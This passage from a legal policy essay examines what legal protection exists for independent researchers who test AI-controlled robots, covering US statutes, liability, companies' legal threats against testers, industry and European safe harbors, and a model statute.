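**Vehicles.** The federal ban on disabling a car's safety equipment applies to the motor trade, so it normally doesn't cover a university laboratory, but it might cover a security firm that also repairs customers' cars for money. The Clean Air Act forbids anyone from knowingly disabling emissions controls, which can affect tests of a petrol car with driving software but not tests of an electric robot.

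State law applies to testing on public roads. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to have a permit and $5 million of insurance or equivalent cover. Its definition of a manufacturer includes someone who fits autonomous technology to an existing vehicle. A laboratory that replaces the driving model in a car might therefore count as a manufacturer, but one that only reads the original model in a garage should not.

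There is no permit for testing other people's driverless taxis from the pavement. In 2023 activists in San Francisco found that they could immobilise the cars by putting a traffic cone on the bonnet. Waymo called this vandalism and said it would report them to the police. The activists were protesting, but a tester who holds up a misleading sign to see whether a taxi obeys it could face the same complaint. Even if she breaks no lock and needs no exemption, she may be obstructing traffic or endangering the passengers.

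**Drones.** Flying a small drone outdoors for research generally requires a certified remote pilot under the Federal Aviation Administration's Part 107 rules. The pilot must make sure the drone poses no undue hazard if she loses control "for any reason". A takeover test causes loss of control on purpose, so the laboratory has to plan for the attack to succeed. These rules don't apply indoors, so such a test is much easier to run in a netted hall.

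**Radio equipment.** Connecting to a robot over Bluetooth with an ordinary adapter raises no special problem under radio law, but jamming does. The Communications Act forbids wilful interference with authorised signals, and Marriott paid $600,000 in 2014 to settle claims that a hotel had blocked its guests' Wi-Fi hotspots. To check whether a robot stops safely when it loses its connection, a tester can unplug the router instead of jamming the signal. Faking or blocking a satellite signal requires a shielded room and probably advice from the Federal Communications Commission.

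**Medical devices.** The FDA mainly regulates companies that make and sell devices, not people who take one apart on a bench. But a test that involves a patient, such as a study of a consenting patient's pacemaker, would normally need approval from an ethics board, and also from the FDA if it posed a significant risk. Testing a care robot with patients could require the same approvals if its maker sells it for treatment.

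### Injuring a bystander

A copyright exemption does not protect a tester from liability if a test hurts someone. She is liable for negligence if she failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the injury. Reasonable care when testing a robot arm would presumably include a barrier, an emergency stop that works without the robot's software, and a dummy in place of a person. Volunteers can sign a waiver, but it would not cover a visitor who wanders in.

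Criminal law can also apply to an individual who supervises a test. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Unlike Vasquez, who worked for Uber, an outside tester would have had no employer to share the blame.

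Altering the machine increases the tester's exposure to liability. A maker facing an injury claim can argue that the robot was safe until somebody removed its force limit, and detailed laboratory notes make that easier to prove. If a laboratory publishes working attack code and a burglar uses it to hurt a householder, the laboratory would usually not be liable, because the burglar's crime breaks the chain of causation. A court might decide otherwise if the laboratory had ignored a clear warning that no fix was available.

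The liability standard could become stricter. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, proposed to senators that developers and deployers of AI be strictly liable for serious physical injuries or deaths linked to an AI-related cyber incident, LaCasse reported. They would have to pay even if they had taken every precaution. Depending on how Congress defined a deployer, the rule could cover a laboratory whose agent took over a robot.

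### Threats against testers

In 2017 Kevin Finisterre, who later helped disclose the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots, found that DJI had left private keys to its servers in publicly available code. The keys gave access to customers' flight logs and identity documents. He reported this to DJI's new reward programme, and the company offered him $30,000. But its proposed agreement would have restricted what he could say, and DJI also sent him a letter that mentioned the CFAA. Several lawyers told him that signing was risky. He turned down the money and published his account, and DJI publicly called him a hacker who had refused its terms.

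DJI had a valid legal point, because Finisterre had accessed its servers and not just his own drone. But DJI had invited people to report flaws before deciding what protection it would give them.

Other companies have acted against people who tested physical products.

| Year | Product | What the company did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Boston subway fare cards | The transit authority sued three MIT students before a conference talk | A judge blocked the talk; another lifted the order after the conference |
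| 2013 | Car immobilisers | Volkswagen won an English court order against publication | The researchers published in 2015 with one sentence removed |
| 2015 | CyberLock electronic locks | Lawyers wrote to the security firm IOActive, citing section 1201 | IOActive published |
| 2016 | St. Jude pacemakers | The maker sued a security firm and an investor for defamation | The FDA confirmed flaws in the home transmitter in 2017 |
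| 2022 | Tesla driving software | Tesla demanded the removal of videos showing cars hitting child-sized dummies | Dan O'Dowd, who had paid for the tests, refused |
| 2024 | Newag trains | The maker sued researchers hired by a Polish repair workshop | A Warsaw court took up the case |

The testers in the pacemaker case are the least sympathetic. The investor, Muddy Waters, had bet that St. Jude's share price would fall, and the security firm stood to gain from the bet. Some of the findings were right, but the firm's financial interest is hard to reconcile with research done "solely" in good faith.

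There is little evidence of how much such threats deter people. An NTIA working group surveyed 414 researchers in 2016, and 60% said that fear of legal action might stop them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. This measures reluctance to report flaws, not to look for them, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. No comparable survey covers people who test robots.

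Lawsuits are much rarer than threats. The suits in the table and Sony's case against Hotz add up to five over about sixteen years, two of them in Europe. This isn't a full count, but Weinberg's review of section 1201 cases described none against a security researcher. A laboratory that tests its own robot and behaves sensibly probably has a small chance of being sued.

This encourages testers less than it should. A threatening letter costs a company very little and, as Green warned in 2015, can be enough to stop a graduate student. The few cases tend to settle or end early, so judges seldom decide the questions that worry testers, such as whether Hotz was entitled to break into his own console. Lawyers therefore still have to give testers uncertain advice.

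Most of the companies in the table objected to what testers published or planned to publish. St. Jude and Tesla used defamation law, which was as useful to them as any computer statute could have been. Truth is a defence, but the tester may have to pay a lawyer to prove it. Proving it costs much less if the laboratory has kept its raw video and test logs.

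## Safe harbors outside copyright law

Companies and foreign legislatures have written protections for testers, often against computer crime or contract claims that the copyright exemption does not cover. A tester choosing between them needs to know whom each one protects, for which acts, from whose claims, and on what conditions, and who decides whether she met them. Some promises that look generous are weak because the company that might sue her also decides whether she acted in good faith.

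### Makers' promises

A disclosure policy tells outsiders which systems they may test, how to report a flaw and when they may publish. It becomes a safe harbor when the company adds legal commitments. The most valuable commitment is permission, because both the CFAA and section 1201 are aimed at people who act without it. If the maker owns the software and lets a laboratory decrypt it, the laboratory isn't circumventing anything, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove unauthorised access. If the company only promises not to sue, prosecutors can still bring charges. Companies can also waive licence terms that forbid reverse engineering.

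Testers need permission before they test. In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, had the company pay them $100,000 through its reward programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. A jury later convicted him of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. In *United States v. Sullivan* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected his argument that the agreement had authorised the hackers' access after the fact. Unlike a careful laboratory, the hackers wanted money for their silence, but a laboratory that tests first and accepts the maker's terms only when it sends in its report could face the same problem.

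General Motors opposed the research exemption in 2015 and opened its own disclosure programme in January 2016. It promised not to pursue researchers who met its conditions. One condition was to wait for GM to confirm a fix before publishing, so a researcher could wait indefinitely if GM never finished one. HackerOne runs many such programmes, and its guide *Safe Harbor* now lists GM and John Deere among the organisations that offer safe harbor.

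Tesla offered more in 2018. It promised researchers it had approved, and who had registered their cars, that it would treat their access as authorised and bring no claim under section 1201. It would also honour the warranty and try to reload software that the research had broken. Help with reloading software would be useful to anyone experimenting on a $20,000 robot. But the policy covered only security research, so it did not help Dan O'Dowd when Tesla objected to his videos of its driving software.

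Small differences in a policy's wording can affect which research it protects. IBM (2025) requires research to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM". If a robot maker copied that phrase, it could argue that an accurate report of a dangerous flaw broke the rule by hurting its sales. Anthropic's policy, as CyberScoop quotes it, limits testers to actions "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists. That wording might not cover repeated trials. One successful attempt can prove that a login page is broken, but testers may need thousands to measure how often a robot swings a knife at someone.

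Connected medical devices are a partial exception to this voluntary approach. Since 2023, US law has required companies seeking approval for such devices to give the FDA a plan for handling flaws, including coordinated disclosure. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most connected products, which should include home robots, to have a disclosure policy. Neither law requires makers to promise not to sue, so a maker could comply and still threaten someone who reports a flaw.

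Robot makers such as Unitree and DJI already pay for some vulnerability reports, but a reward doesn't settle whether the test was authorised, as Finisterre's dispute with DJI showed.

The main objection to makers' promises is that they bind only the company that makes them. Woolslayer (2025), in *A Safer Future for Security Research*, accepts this, although he works for HackerOne, and argues that researchers also need protection in national law. A company can reduce the problem by seeking similar promises from third parties. GitHub, which hosts code for software developers, says in its reward programme's terms that it will pass details of a report to an affected third party only after that party promises not to sue. A robot maker could ask the same of the supplier of its on-board model, though the supplier might refuse.

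### HackerOne's framework for AI research

After the Copyright Office refused the AI exemption in 2024, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, wrote in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* that researchers were still working "at times in a legal gray area". On January 20, 2026, HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of promises that companies can adopt.

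An organization that adopts HackerOne's (2026) safe harbor for AI research agrees to treat good-faith research as authorized and not to take legal action over it. The organization also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorized work. The protected research includes probing a model's behavior, unintended outputs and ways to bypass its safety measures. A laboratory studying why a robot hands over a knife blade first would therefore not have to describe the fault as a security flaw to be protected.

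The promise covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and adopting it doesn't add any product to the company's programme. A robot maker could display the badge while listing only its website for testing. Even if the maker listed the robot, a supplier might own the model inside. The maker arguably controls that model through software updates, but a laboratory would want the maker to confirm this in its policy.

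Under HackerOne's guidance, a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was done in good faith. If the company and the researcher can't agree, they should look to best practices and standards. The company also can't retroactively withdraw protection from research that qualified. But there is no arbitrator, so a laboratory and a manufacturer that still disagree could end up in court.

Adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne page. The launch announcement listed Anthropic and General Motors as HackerOne customers but did not name any company that had adopted the new terms.

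HackerOne sells AI red-teaming, reward programmes and other testing services, and it offers the framework to its own customers, so a sceptic could fairly call the framework a sales tool. HackerOne also has a commercial reason to protect researchers, because it needs them to keep sending reports. But its customers pay it, and a large customer that wanted to threaten a researcher would be a harder test of the framework.

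### Protecting the tester's account as well

Much of this approach appeared earlier in a proposal by 23 researchers, including Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney repeatedly banned. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI developers to make one legal and one technical commitment.

Under the legal commitment, a developer would promise not to sue, to treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, to make no section 1201 claim and to waive conflicting terms of use. In return, researchers would test only the listed systems, report flaws promptly, respect privacy and keep details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. The developer could not be the sole judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

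Under the technical commitment, developers would make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, review requests for access independently, and let researchers appeal suspensions. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to keep researchers anonymous. They relied on informal discussions among people who had chosen to do this work, and acknowledged that this left out anyone already deterred from it.

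A robot tester may need the technical commitment more than a chatbot tester does, because losing the account can disable an expensive machine. The maker would have to commit to keeping its remote services running during the study, or at least to letting the laboratory return the robot for a refund.

Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or nonprofit groups approve researchers on the developer's behalf, to make access fairer. The University of Michigan already did something similar for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. Each approving organisation would be responsible for misuse traced to its access keys. Developers would no longer be able to favour friendly researchers directly, though they could still do so indirectly by choosing only friendly universities.

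Developers might worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answered that protection depends on what someone did, which a court can examine afterwards, so a person who broke the law or the disclosure rules would gain nothing. Reviewing conduct afterwards works reasonably well for a chatbot, but a careless robot tester may injure someone before a court can deny protection.

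OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the limits remained somewhat unclear. Meta and Anthropic at that time reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer of foundation models, the large models that other products build on, offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI also runs a network of outside red-teamers, some of whom work only five to ten hours a year, but they don't count as independent testers here because OpenAI selects them and commissions their work.

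Longpre and a larger group followed up in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which HackerOne lists among the recommendations behind its framework. They proposed standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes with safe harbors that cover more than security, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system would suit robots well. If several makers use the same on-board model, a laboratory that finds a dangerous response in one robot should be able to warn every maker.

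### Belgium and Portugal

Ethical hacking has been legal in Belgium under certain conditions since February 15, 2023, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025). A tester who meets those conditions doesn't need a promise from the company. The change protects any person or organisation, including employees who test their own employer's systems, according to DLA Piper's *Ethical hacking is now allowed under Belgian law* (2023). Parliament restated the rules in an April 2024 law.

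The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Vulnerability reporting to the CCB* states that a tester may enter a system without permission, copy data, intercept communications and develop hacking tools if each step is necessary and proportionate to finding and reporting a flaw. These acts would otherwise be crimes. The protection covers specific computer, communications and secrecy offences, but not copyright offences.

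The conditions are strict:

- She must send a short notice to the company and the Centre within 24 hours of finding a potential flaw, and a full report within 72 hours.
- She can't seek payment for the findings unless the company agreed to it beforehand.
- She can't install malicious software, steal passwords, trick staff or overload servers.
- She needs a written agreement before testing certain bodies, including the police, the defence ministry and the main nuclear sites.
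- She can't publish the flaw without the Centre's agreement.

A Belgian tester must also stop once she has proved the flaw on a small scale. Tokay0's test on his own second Shark vacuum would probably fall within this limit, but his count of other people's vacuums would be harder to defend.

The Centre and the public prosecutor's office check whether a tester met the conditions, so the maker doesn't decide. But giving a government agency control over publication creates another problem, because the published procedure sets no date after which the tester may speak, and the Centre takes the company's position into account. A defender could answer that the Centre has less reason than the maker to hide a flaw, since it doesn't sell the product, and that customers are safer if the fix comes first. That answer would be more convincing if the procedure set a deadline.

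Belgian law also can't protect a tester from liability under foreign law. A laboratory in Brussels that follows a robot's connection to a server in California may still be liable under American law.

Portugal published a similar exemption on December 4, 2025, in Decree-Law 125/2025, and it came into force on April 3, 2026, according to ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026). Courts have therefore had little time to interpret it. Woolslayer explains that a tester must act only to find vulnerabilities, use proportionate methods and immediately tell the system's owner, the holder of any data and the national cybersecurity authority. The tester must also delete any data obtained within ten days of the vulnerability being fixed. The exemption bans harmful techniques much as Belgium's does.

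It is less clear whether Portugal's law protects testers who are paid. Woolslayer describes the rule as forbidding "improper financial gain", whereas Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* says testers must not act for economic advantage. The stricter version could deny protection to a freelance tester hoping for a reward, even if the company advertised it.

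### Reform in Britain, Germany and the American states

Daniel Cuthbert, co-chair of the British government's Cyber Security Advisory Board, was the first to publicise Portugal's new law protecting ethical hackers, according to Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution*. Britain still had the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which has no defence for good-faith research. Security Minister Dan Jarvis promised one in December 2025. In May 2026 the government announced plans to update the Act and "unlock the power of cyber security professionals", according to DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026).

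The details disappointed many researchers. Sources briefed on the plan told The Record (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*) that the defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems. Testers would have to be British nationals accredited through the UK Cyber Security Council, about 300 people, or 0.4% of the workforce. They would have to do the work personally and stop as soon as they identified a flaw, before confirming that it was real. The plan did not address whether a tester could use an AI agent.

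The government worries that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. Industry representatives replied that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and have not reported trouble prosecuting criminals. The Home Office told The Record that it was still refining the proposal.

The same reform would give police more power over suspects. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) reports that these orders could restrict what people do before there is enough evidence to prosecute them, and that they are due in late 2027 or early 2028. A defence that applies only at trial might not help a tester who receives an order before any trial.

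Germany is an odd example of a safer country. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 after he found a password in a company's software, used it to open the company's database and discovered that other people's data was exposed. An appeal court upheld the conviction that November. His situation closely resembled tokay0's with the Shark certificate.

In November 2024, Germany's justice ministry published a draft bill that would have protected people who access a system to find and report a flaw, if the access was necessary. The governing coalition collapsed within days, and the bill did not pass. The parties that formed the next government promised legal certainty for security research in their 2025 coalition agreement.

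At least one U.S. state has a statute of this kind. Since 2016, Washington State's computer crime law has excluded "white hat security research" from its definition of acting without authorization. The law's definition of that research resembles the federal research exemption, but the exclusion doesn't protect researchers from the CFAA or other states' laws.

Newer state proposals mostly regulate AI developers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examined ten bills and found that none has a safe harbor for security research that uses AI. One Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". Disclose.io campaigns for safe harbors, so its concern is to be expected, but a developer could well respond to such a rule by refusing to help laboratories look for flaws in their own robots.

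### Unsafe behaviour without an attacker

The table compares the AI terms, the 2024 proposal and the three European approaches. Only the Belgian and Portuguese rules are law.

| | HackerOne's AI terms | Longpre and colleagues | Belgium | Portugal | UK plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Good-faith AI researchers | Anyone who follows the rules | Any person or organisation | Anyone who meets the conditions | About 300 accredited people |
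| For what acts | Testing AI behaviour in listed products | Testing for any flaw, including forbidden outputs | Finding and reporting vulnerabilities | Finding and reporting vulnerabilities | Scanning internet-facing systems |
| Against whom | The adopting company | The developer | Belgian prosecutors, for listed offences | Portuguese prosecutors | UK prosecutors |
| Main conditions | Good faith and avoiding harm | Prompt reporting and a period of confidentiality | Reports in 24 and 72 hours; no publication without consent | Immediate reporting; deletion of data | Testing in person; stopping at the first sign of a flaw |
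| Who decides | Both sides, guided by best practices | Not the developer alone | The Centre and prosecutors | Presumably prosecutors and courts | Courts |

HackerOne's AI terms and the proposal by Longpre and colleagues would both cover research on a robot that hands over a knife blade first. Belgium defines a vulnerability as a flaw that "can be exploited by a cyber threat". That should cover a robot that obeys instructions on a stranger's printed card, and perhaps the knife fault, but not slower service for people with foreign accents. Portugal's exemption is also limited to vulnerabilities, so it probably leaves out the accent research too. The British plan would not protect any of these tests.

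As with the Justice Department's policy, this gap matters mainly when a laboratory has to query a model on the maker's servers. In that case, HackerOne's terms would cover a study of biased or dangerous behaviour, but only if the maker had adopted them and listed the service for testing.

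## How a safe harbor for testing robots could be written

For legal protection, robot testers today have to rely on a combination of a copyright exemption, a policy for federal prosecutors and whatever the robot's maker has promised. Congress could instead write a single rule to protect them.

Suppose a university laboratory buys a humanoid robot for $20,000 and accepts the maker's terms, which forbid reverse engineering. The laboratory breaks three digital locks: the start-up check, the encryption on the firmware and the separate encryption on the on-board model. The maker updates the software three times during the study, and the laboratory has to break all three locks again after each update, for a total of twelve circumventions. The researchers talk to the robot and show it printed cards while a child-sized dummy stands within its reach. One of them then finds a key in the firmware that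 seems to give access to the maker's servers.

### The argument for protection

The argument for a robot safe harbor has four premises:

1. Makers miss some dangerous flaws and withhold others.
2. Independent testers find flaws that makers have missed or withheld.
3. Legal risk deters some of these testers.
4. Protection would reduce that risk and prevent more harm than it caused.

Plenty of evidence shows that makers miss flaws, including the hacked Jeep and the Bluetooth takeover of Unitree's robots. Makers also withhold safety information, though this is harder to document. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to the federal road safety regulator. In November 2024 it admitted that the report was false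 and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. A year later Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure, sued the company, alleging that it had fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure denied his account, and his allegations are much weaker evidence than Cruise's admission.

Independent testers have a long record of finding security flaws. Specter said that many consumer protection cases start with outsiders' work, citing a dataset on the Federal Trade Commission that he had compiled with Andrew Sellars. Testers have a much shorter record of finding dangerous behaviour. AI researchers have made robot arms do dangerous things, but mostly with models that anyone can download. Outside testing also can't reveal everything a company withholds. For example, nobody could have learned what Cruise left out of its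 report by taking apart one of its cars.

Most of the evidence that legal risk deters testers comes from the testers themselves. Some described abandoned projects to the Copyright Office in 2015, and in August 2026 Blaze and Bellovin reported recent threats. All of these accounts concern security research. Evidence that legal risk deters testing of AI behaviour is very thin, and Cohen acknowledged that this was one reason the 2024 request failed.

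The claim that protection would prevent more harm than it caused has the weakest evidence of the four, because nobody has measured the harm on either side. Some indirect support comes from the research exemption, which has covered every kind of device since 2018. This year nobody opposed its renewal strongly enough to make the U.S. Copyright Office reconsider it, and carmakers would presumably have mentioned any injury they knew of. But a good safety record with routers and voting machines is weak evidence about a machine that can walk across a room and grab someone. It is also unclear how far protection would reduce testers' fear of legal action, since a company can send a threatening letter whatever the statute provides. A safe harbor could produce some of the missing evidence by requiring testers to report every injury.

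### Six possible routes

None of the routes below would excuse a tester who injures someone.

| Route | What it covers | Who can grant it | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the present exemption | Unlocking a robot to look for security flaws | The Librarian, who already has | Behaviour without a security flaw; tools; servers; contracts |
| Petition for a wider exemption | Unlocking to study dangerous behaviour too | The Librarian, advised by the Register | Tools; servers; contracts; expiry after three years |
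| Amend section 1201 | Unlocking, tools and paid help, permanently | Congress | Servers; contracts |
| Add a defence to computer crime law | Limited tests of the maker's servers | Congress for the CFAA; states for their own laws | Section 1201; contracts |
| Let a safety regulator authorise testers | Unlocking and tools, for work the agency wants | The agency, by contract | Servers; the tester's freedom to choose and publish |
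| Make permission a condition of sale | Anything the maker can authorise, including server tests | Congress, or large buyers through their contracts | Suppliers' claims; other customers' property |

The laboratory can already use the present exemption for much of its work. OpenPolicy (2023) told the Copyright Office that the exemption may cover AI faults that threaten the physical safety of a machine's users. A tester can cite that reading, but OpenPolicy is an advocate and still wanted a new exemption to remove the doubt. No other exemption in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) fits better. One lets people unlock voice assistants, which arguably include a humanoid robot that takes spoken orders. However, that exemption is for adding and removing software, so it wouldn't cover a study of how the robot behaves.

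**A wider exemption.** Petitions for the current round closed on August 24, 2026. The previous deadline was August 25, 2023, according to Weinberg's calendar, so the next one will probably fall in late August 2029. The full evidence would be due that December, and the Librarian would adopt a rule in October 2030. After the 2024 refusal, NTIA complained that the process could not take up new problems until 2027 at the earliest, and robot testers may now have to wait until 2030.

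The petition is easy to write. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petition for New Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026) calls for a short statement of the works, the devices, the purpose, the users and the barriers. The laboratory could name on-board models "and related data files", a phrase from the medical repair exemption, to avoid an argument about whether weights are programs. It would then need to show that the ban had stopped somebody from doing this research. NTIA might well support the petition, as it supported the AI request, but its support is not decisive. Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, said in 2024 that disagreement between the Office and NTIA was "not necessarily new", according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

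**An amendment to section 1201.** Only Congress can lift the tool ban. It could also adopt Weinberg's proposal to tie the circumvention ban to infringement, which would protect fair use whatever the laboratory was studying. Congress has not acted on the Copyright Office's 2017 advice to expand the security exemptions.

The laboratory doesn't need **a computer crime defence** while it works on its own robot, but the defence becomes useful once the researcher wants to try the key she found. Washington State's exclusion for "white hat" research is a possible model. A federal defence would leave state laws in place unless Congress overrode them.

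**Authorisation by a regulator.** The Consumer Product Safety Commission has the power to test products and to hire others to test them. It could commission the laboratory's study under section 1201(e), the permanent exemption for government work. That exemption sets no minimum fee. The matching exception in the CFAA covers only law enforcement and intelligence agencies, so the contract probably wouldn't protect a test of the maker's servers.

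The laboratory would also give up some freedom. The agency would choose which robots to study. The agency generally has to give a maker 15 days to comment before it publicly identifies a product, and a laboratory working for the agency might have to wait as well.

A law could require manufacturers to permit independent testing as a condition of selling their robots. This would cover more than any other single measure, because permission gives testers a defense to claims under both section 1201 and the CFAA. The EU's Digital Services Act is a partial precedent, since it requires very large online platforms to give vetted researchers access to data. Such a law would be harder for American states to impose. In *Association of American Publishers v. Frosh* (2022), a federal court blocked a Maryland law that made publishers license e-books to libraries, because it conflicted with federal copyright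 law. A state that forced robot makers to license decryption could lose for the same reason. A hospital chain or a city can avoid this problem by refusing to buy robots from suppliers that don't allow independent tests.

For a laboratory starting now, the current exemption is the best route for security research, and a government contract is the safest route for studying dangerous behaviour. In the longer run, Congress would leave the fewest gaps by changing section 1201, the CFAA and the effect of contract terms in one statute.

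### A model provision

The statute could read:

1. *Persons.* Any person may rely on this section, paid or unpaid, except someone who stands to profit from a fall in the maker's share price.
2. *Products.* The section covers any lawfully acquired product, bought or rented, whose movements an AI model chooses. It extends to the programs, model weights and data files stored on the product.
3. *Purposes.* The tester must act in good faith and primarily to find, investigate or correct a security flaw or dangerous behaviour. Dangerous behaviour is anything the product does, in use the maker could foresee, that could injure a person or seriously damage property, whether or not anyone has attacked it.
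4. *Site and bystanders.* Before the product moves, the tester must record the likely hazards, keep people out of its reach and provide a way to cut its power that does not depend on its software. She may test in a public place only if the authorities have closed it. She may let volunteers within reach only with their informed consent and an ethics board's approval.
5. *Other people's devices and data.* The tester may not operate another person's product without that person's consent. If she finds a way into a remote system, she may make the fewest attempts needed to confirm it, using only her own accounts and products, and must then stop. She must delete other people's data within ten days of the fix. She is responsible for the acts of any AI agent she uses.
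6. *Tools and copies.* The tester may make or commission circumvention tools and share them with collaborators, people checking her findings and the safety regulator. She must keep any copied model secure, use it only for testing and delete it once others have had a year to check her findings.
7. *Disclosure.* The tester must report a confirmed flaw to the maker and the regulator within 72 hours, and any injury to the regulator within 24 hours. She may publish the flaw after 90 days, or earlier if the maker has fixed it. The regulator may extend this period once, by 90 days. She may warn users of an immediate danger at any time if she leaves out the method of attack.
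8. *Laws covered.* Compliance is a defence to civil claims and criminal charges under section 1201, the CFAA and state computer crime laws, and to copyright and trade secret claims arising from the test. Contract terms that forbid compliant testing have no effect. Liability for injury still applies, as do the rules on privacy, roads, aircraft, radio and medical devices.
9. *Burden of proof.* If the tester filed a sealed test plan with the regulator before she began, whoever sues or prosecutes her must prove that she broke a condition. Otherwise she must prove that she met the conditions. No court may impound her equipment before it has ruled on this defence.
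10. *Loss of protection.* A tester who knowingly or recklessly breaks a condition loses protection for that act and for later acts that depend on it. She loses all protection if she demands money for her silence or uses a copied model to build or improve another product. A minor mistake, such as a late report, does not remove protection.

Most of these clauses adapt rules that already exist.

| Clause | Precedent | New |
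|---|---|---|
| Persons | The research exemption and Belgian law, which require no profession or degree | Excluding people who bet against the maker |
| Products | "Lawfully acquired" in the research exemption; "related data files" in the medical repair exemption | Naming model weights |
| Purposes | The research exemption for security; OpenPolicy's draft for harmful outputs | The definition of dangerous behaviour |
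| Site and bystanders | The research exemption's duty to avoid harm; barriers and emergency stops in ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots; ethics rules for human research | Making these precautions conditions of a defence to hacking claims |
| Other people's devices and data | Belgium's limit to small-scale proof; Portugal's ten-day deletion rule | Responsibility for AI agents |
| Tools and copies | Sharing with collaborators under section 1201(g); security duties in the text and data mining exemptions | Covering paid specialists; deleting the model |
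| Disclosure | Belgium's 72-hour report; the 90 days that Longpre and colleagues proposed | The single extension; injury reports; early warnings |
| Laws covered | Washington State's exclusion; an EU directive that voids some contract terms against studying a program | One defence to all these claims |
| Burden of proof | Ordinary defences, which the defendant must prove | The sealed plan and its effect; the limit on impounding |
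| Loss of protection | HackerOne's rule against withdrawing protection retroactively | Losing protection act by act |

OpenPolicy's text was broader and would have protected tests for any "biased, discriminatory, or otherwise unintended consequence". Under the draft above, the laboratory could study a robot that ignores some people's shouts of "stop", but not one that only brings them their drinks more slowly. The draft therefore leaves out useful research, but the risk of physical injury is the best reason to override a maker's locks and contracts, and a rule that covered every unintended consequence would protect almost any study of a rival's product. A legislature more worried about discrimination could reasonably choose the broader version.

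OpenPolicy also suggested dropping or clarifying the word "solely", because much of this research takes place in paid audits and reward programmes. But it kept the word in its own definition of AI research. Replacing "solely" with "primarily" would avoid the problem and still exclude someone who tests a robot mainly to copy it.

The defence has to cover copyright infringement as well as section 1201, because owners rarely rely on section 1201 alone. A tester with a defence only to section 1201 would probably still face an infringement claim. All 12 lawsuits that Weinberg considered close to the ban's purpose included one. Two of the 12 ended in the owner's favour, eight settled confidentially and two were still pending. In the cases with a public outcome, no owner won on circumvention but lost on infringement.

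The draft would not let a shop sell unlocking kits to lawful users. Weinberg suspects that the tool ban burdens these users even more than the ban on circumvention does, because those without technical skills can't use the exemptions they have. But a kit that extracts the on-board model from every robot of one type would be at least as useful to a copyist as to a tester, so it seems better to limit the sharing of tools to people involved in the research.

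### Objections specific to robots

**Bystanders.** A mistake in testing a robot may break a bystander's arm, whereas a chatbot may just give an offensive answer. Compensation doesn't undo an injury, so the draft requires precautions before the robot moves and leaves the tester fully liable if those precautions fail.

Keeping people "out of its reach" takes more precautions with a humanoid than with an arm bolted to a bench, because a humanoid that has been made to ignore commands may walk out of the room. The researchers would need a locked room or a tether, and a drone tester would need a net. Congress could also require insurance, as California does for driverless cars on public roads. But a $5 million policy would shut out hobbyists and many small laboratories, so it would make more sense to require insurance only for heavy or fast machines.

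**Rivals.** Makers have good reason to worry that competitors will copy their on-board models. A competitor could buy a robot, file a test plan, extract the model and use it to train its own robot. Trade secret law allows reverse engineering and copyright may not protect the weights, so the lock and the licence may be a maker's only legal protection, and the draft overrides both.

Under the draft, a competitor who did that would lose all protection, and the maker could sue. But the misuse would be hard to prove. A competitor can already unlock a robot in private and hope that nobody finds out, but under the draft it would also have a respectable explanation if caught.

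The safe harbor should cover competitors, with limits, because they have the money and skill to find serious flaws. Google's Project Zero team, for example, regularly reports flaws in Apple's and Microsoft's products. Competitors should be allowed to unlock the firmware but required to leave the model's weights encrypted. A university laboratory that doesn't sell robots would still be allowed to extract the weights.

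Robots of the same type run the same software, so an attack that works on one may work on thousands, as it did with the Shark vacuums. If a maker can fix the flaw with one update, 90 days should be plenty. Some flaws in Unitree's firmware took longer to fix, so the regulator can extend the period.

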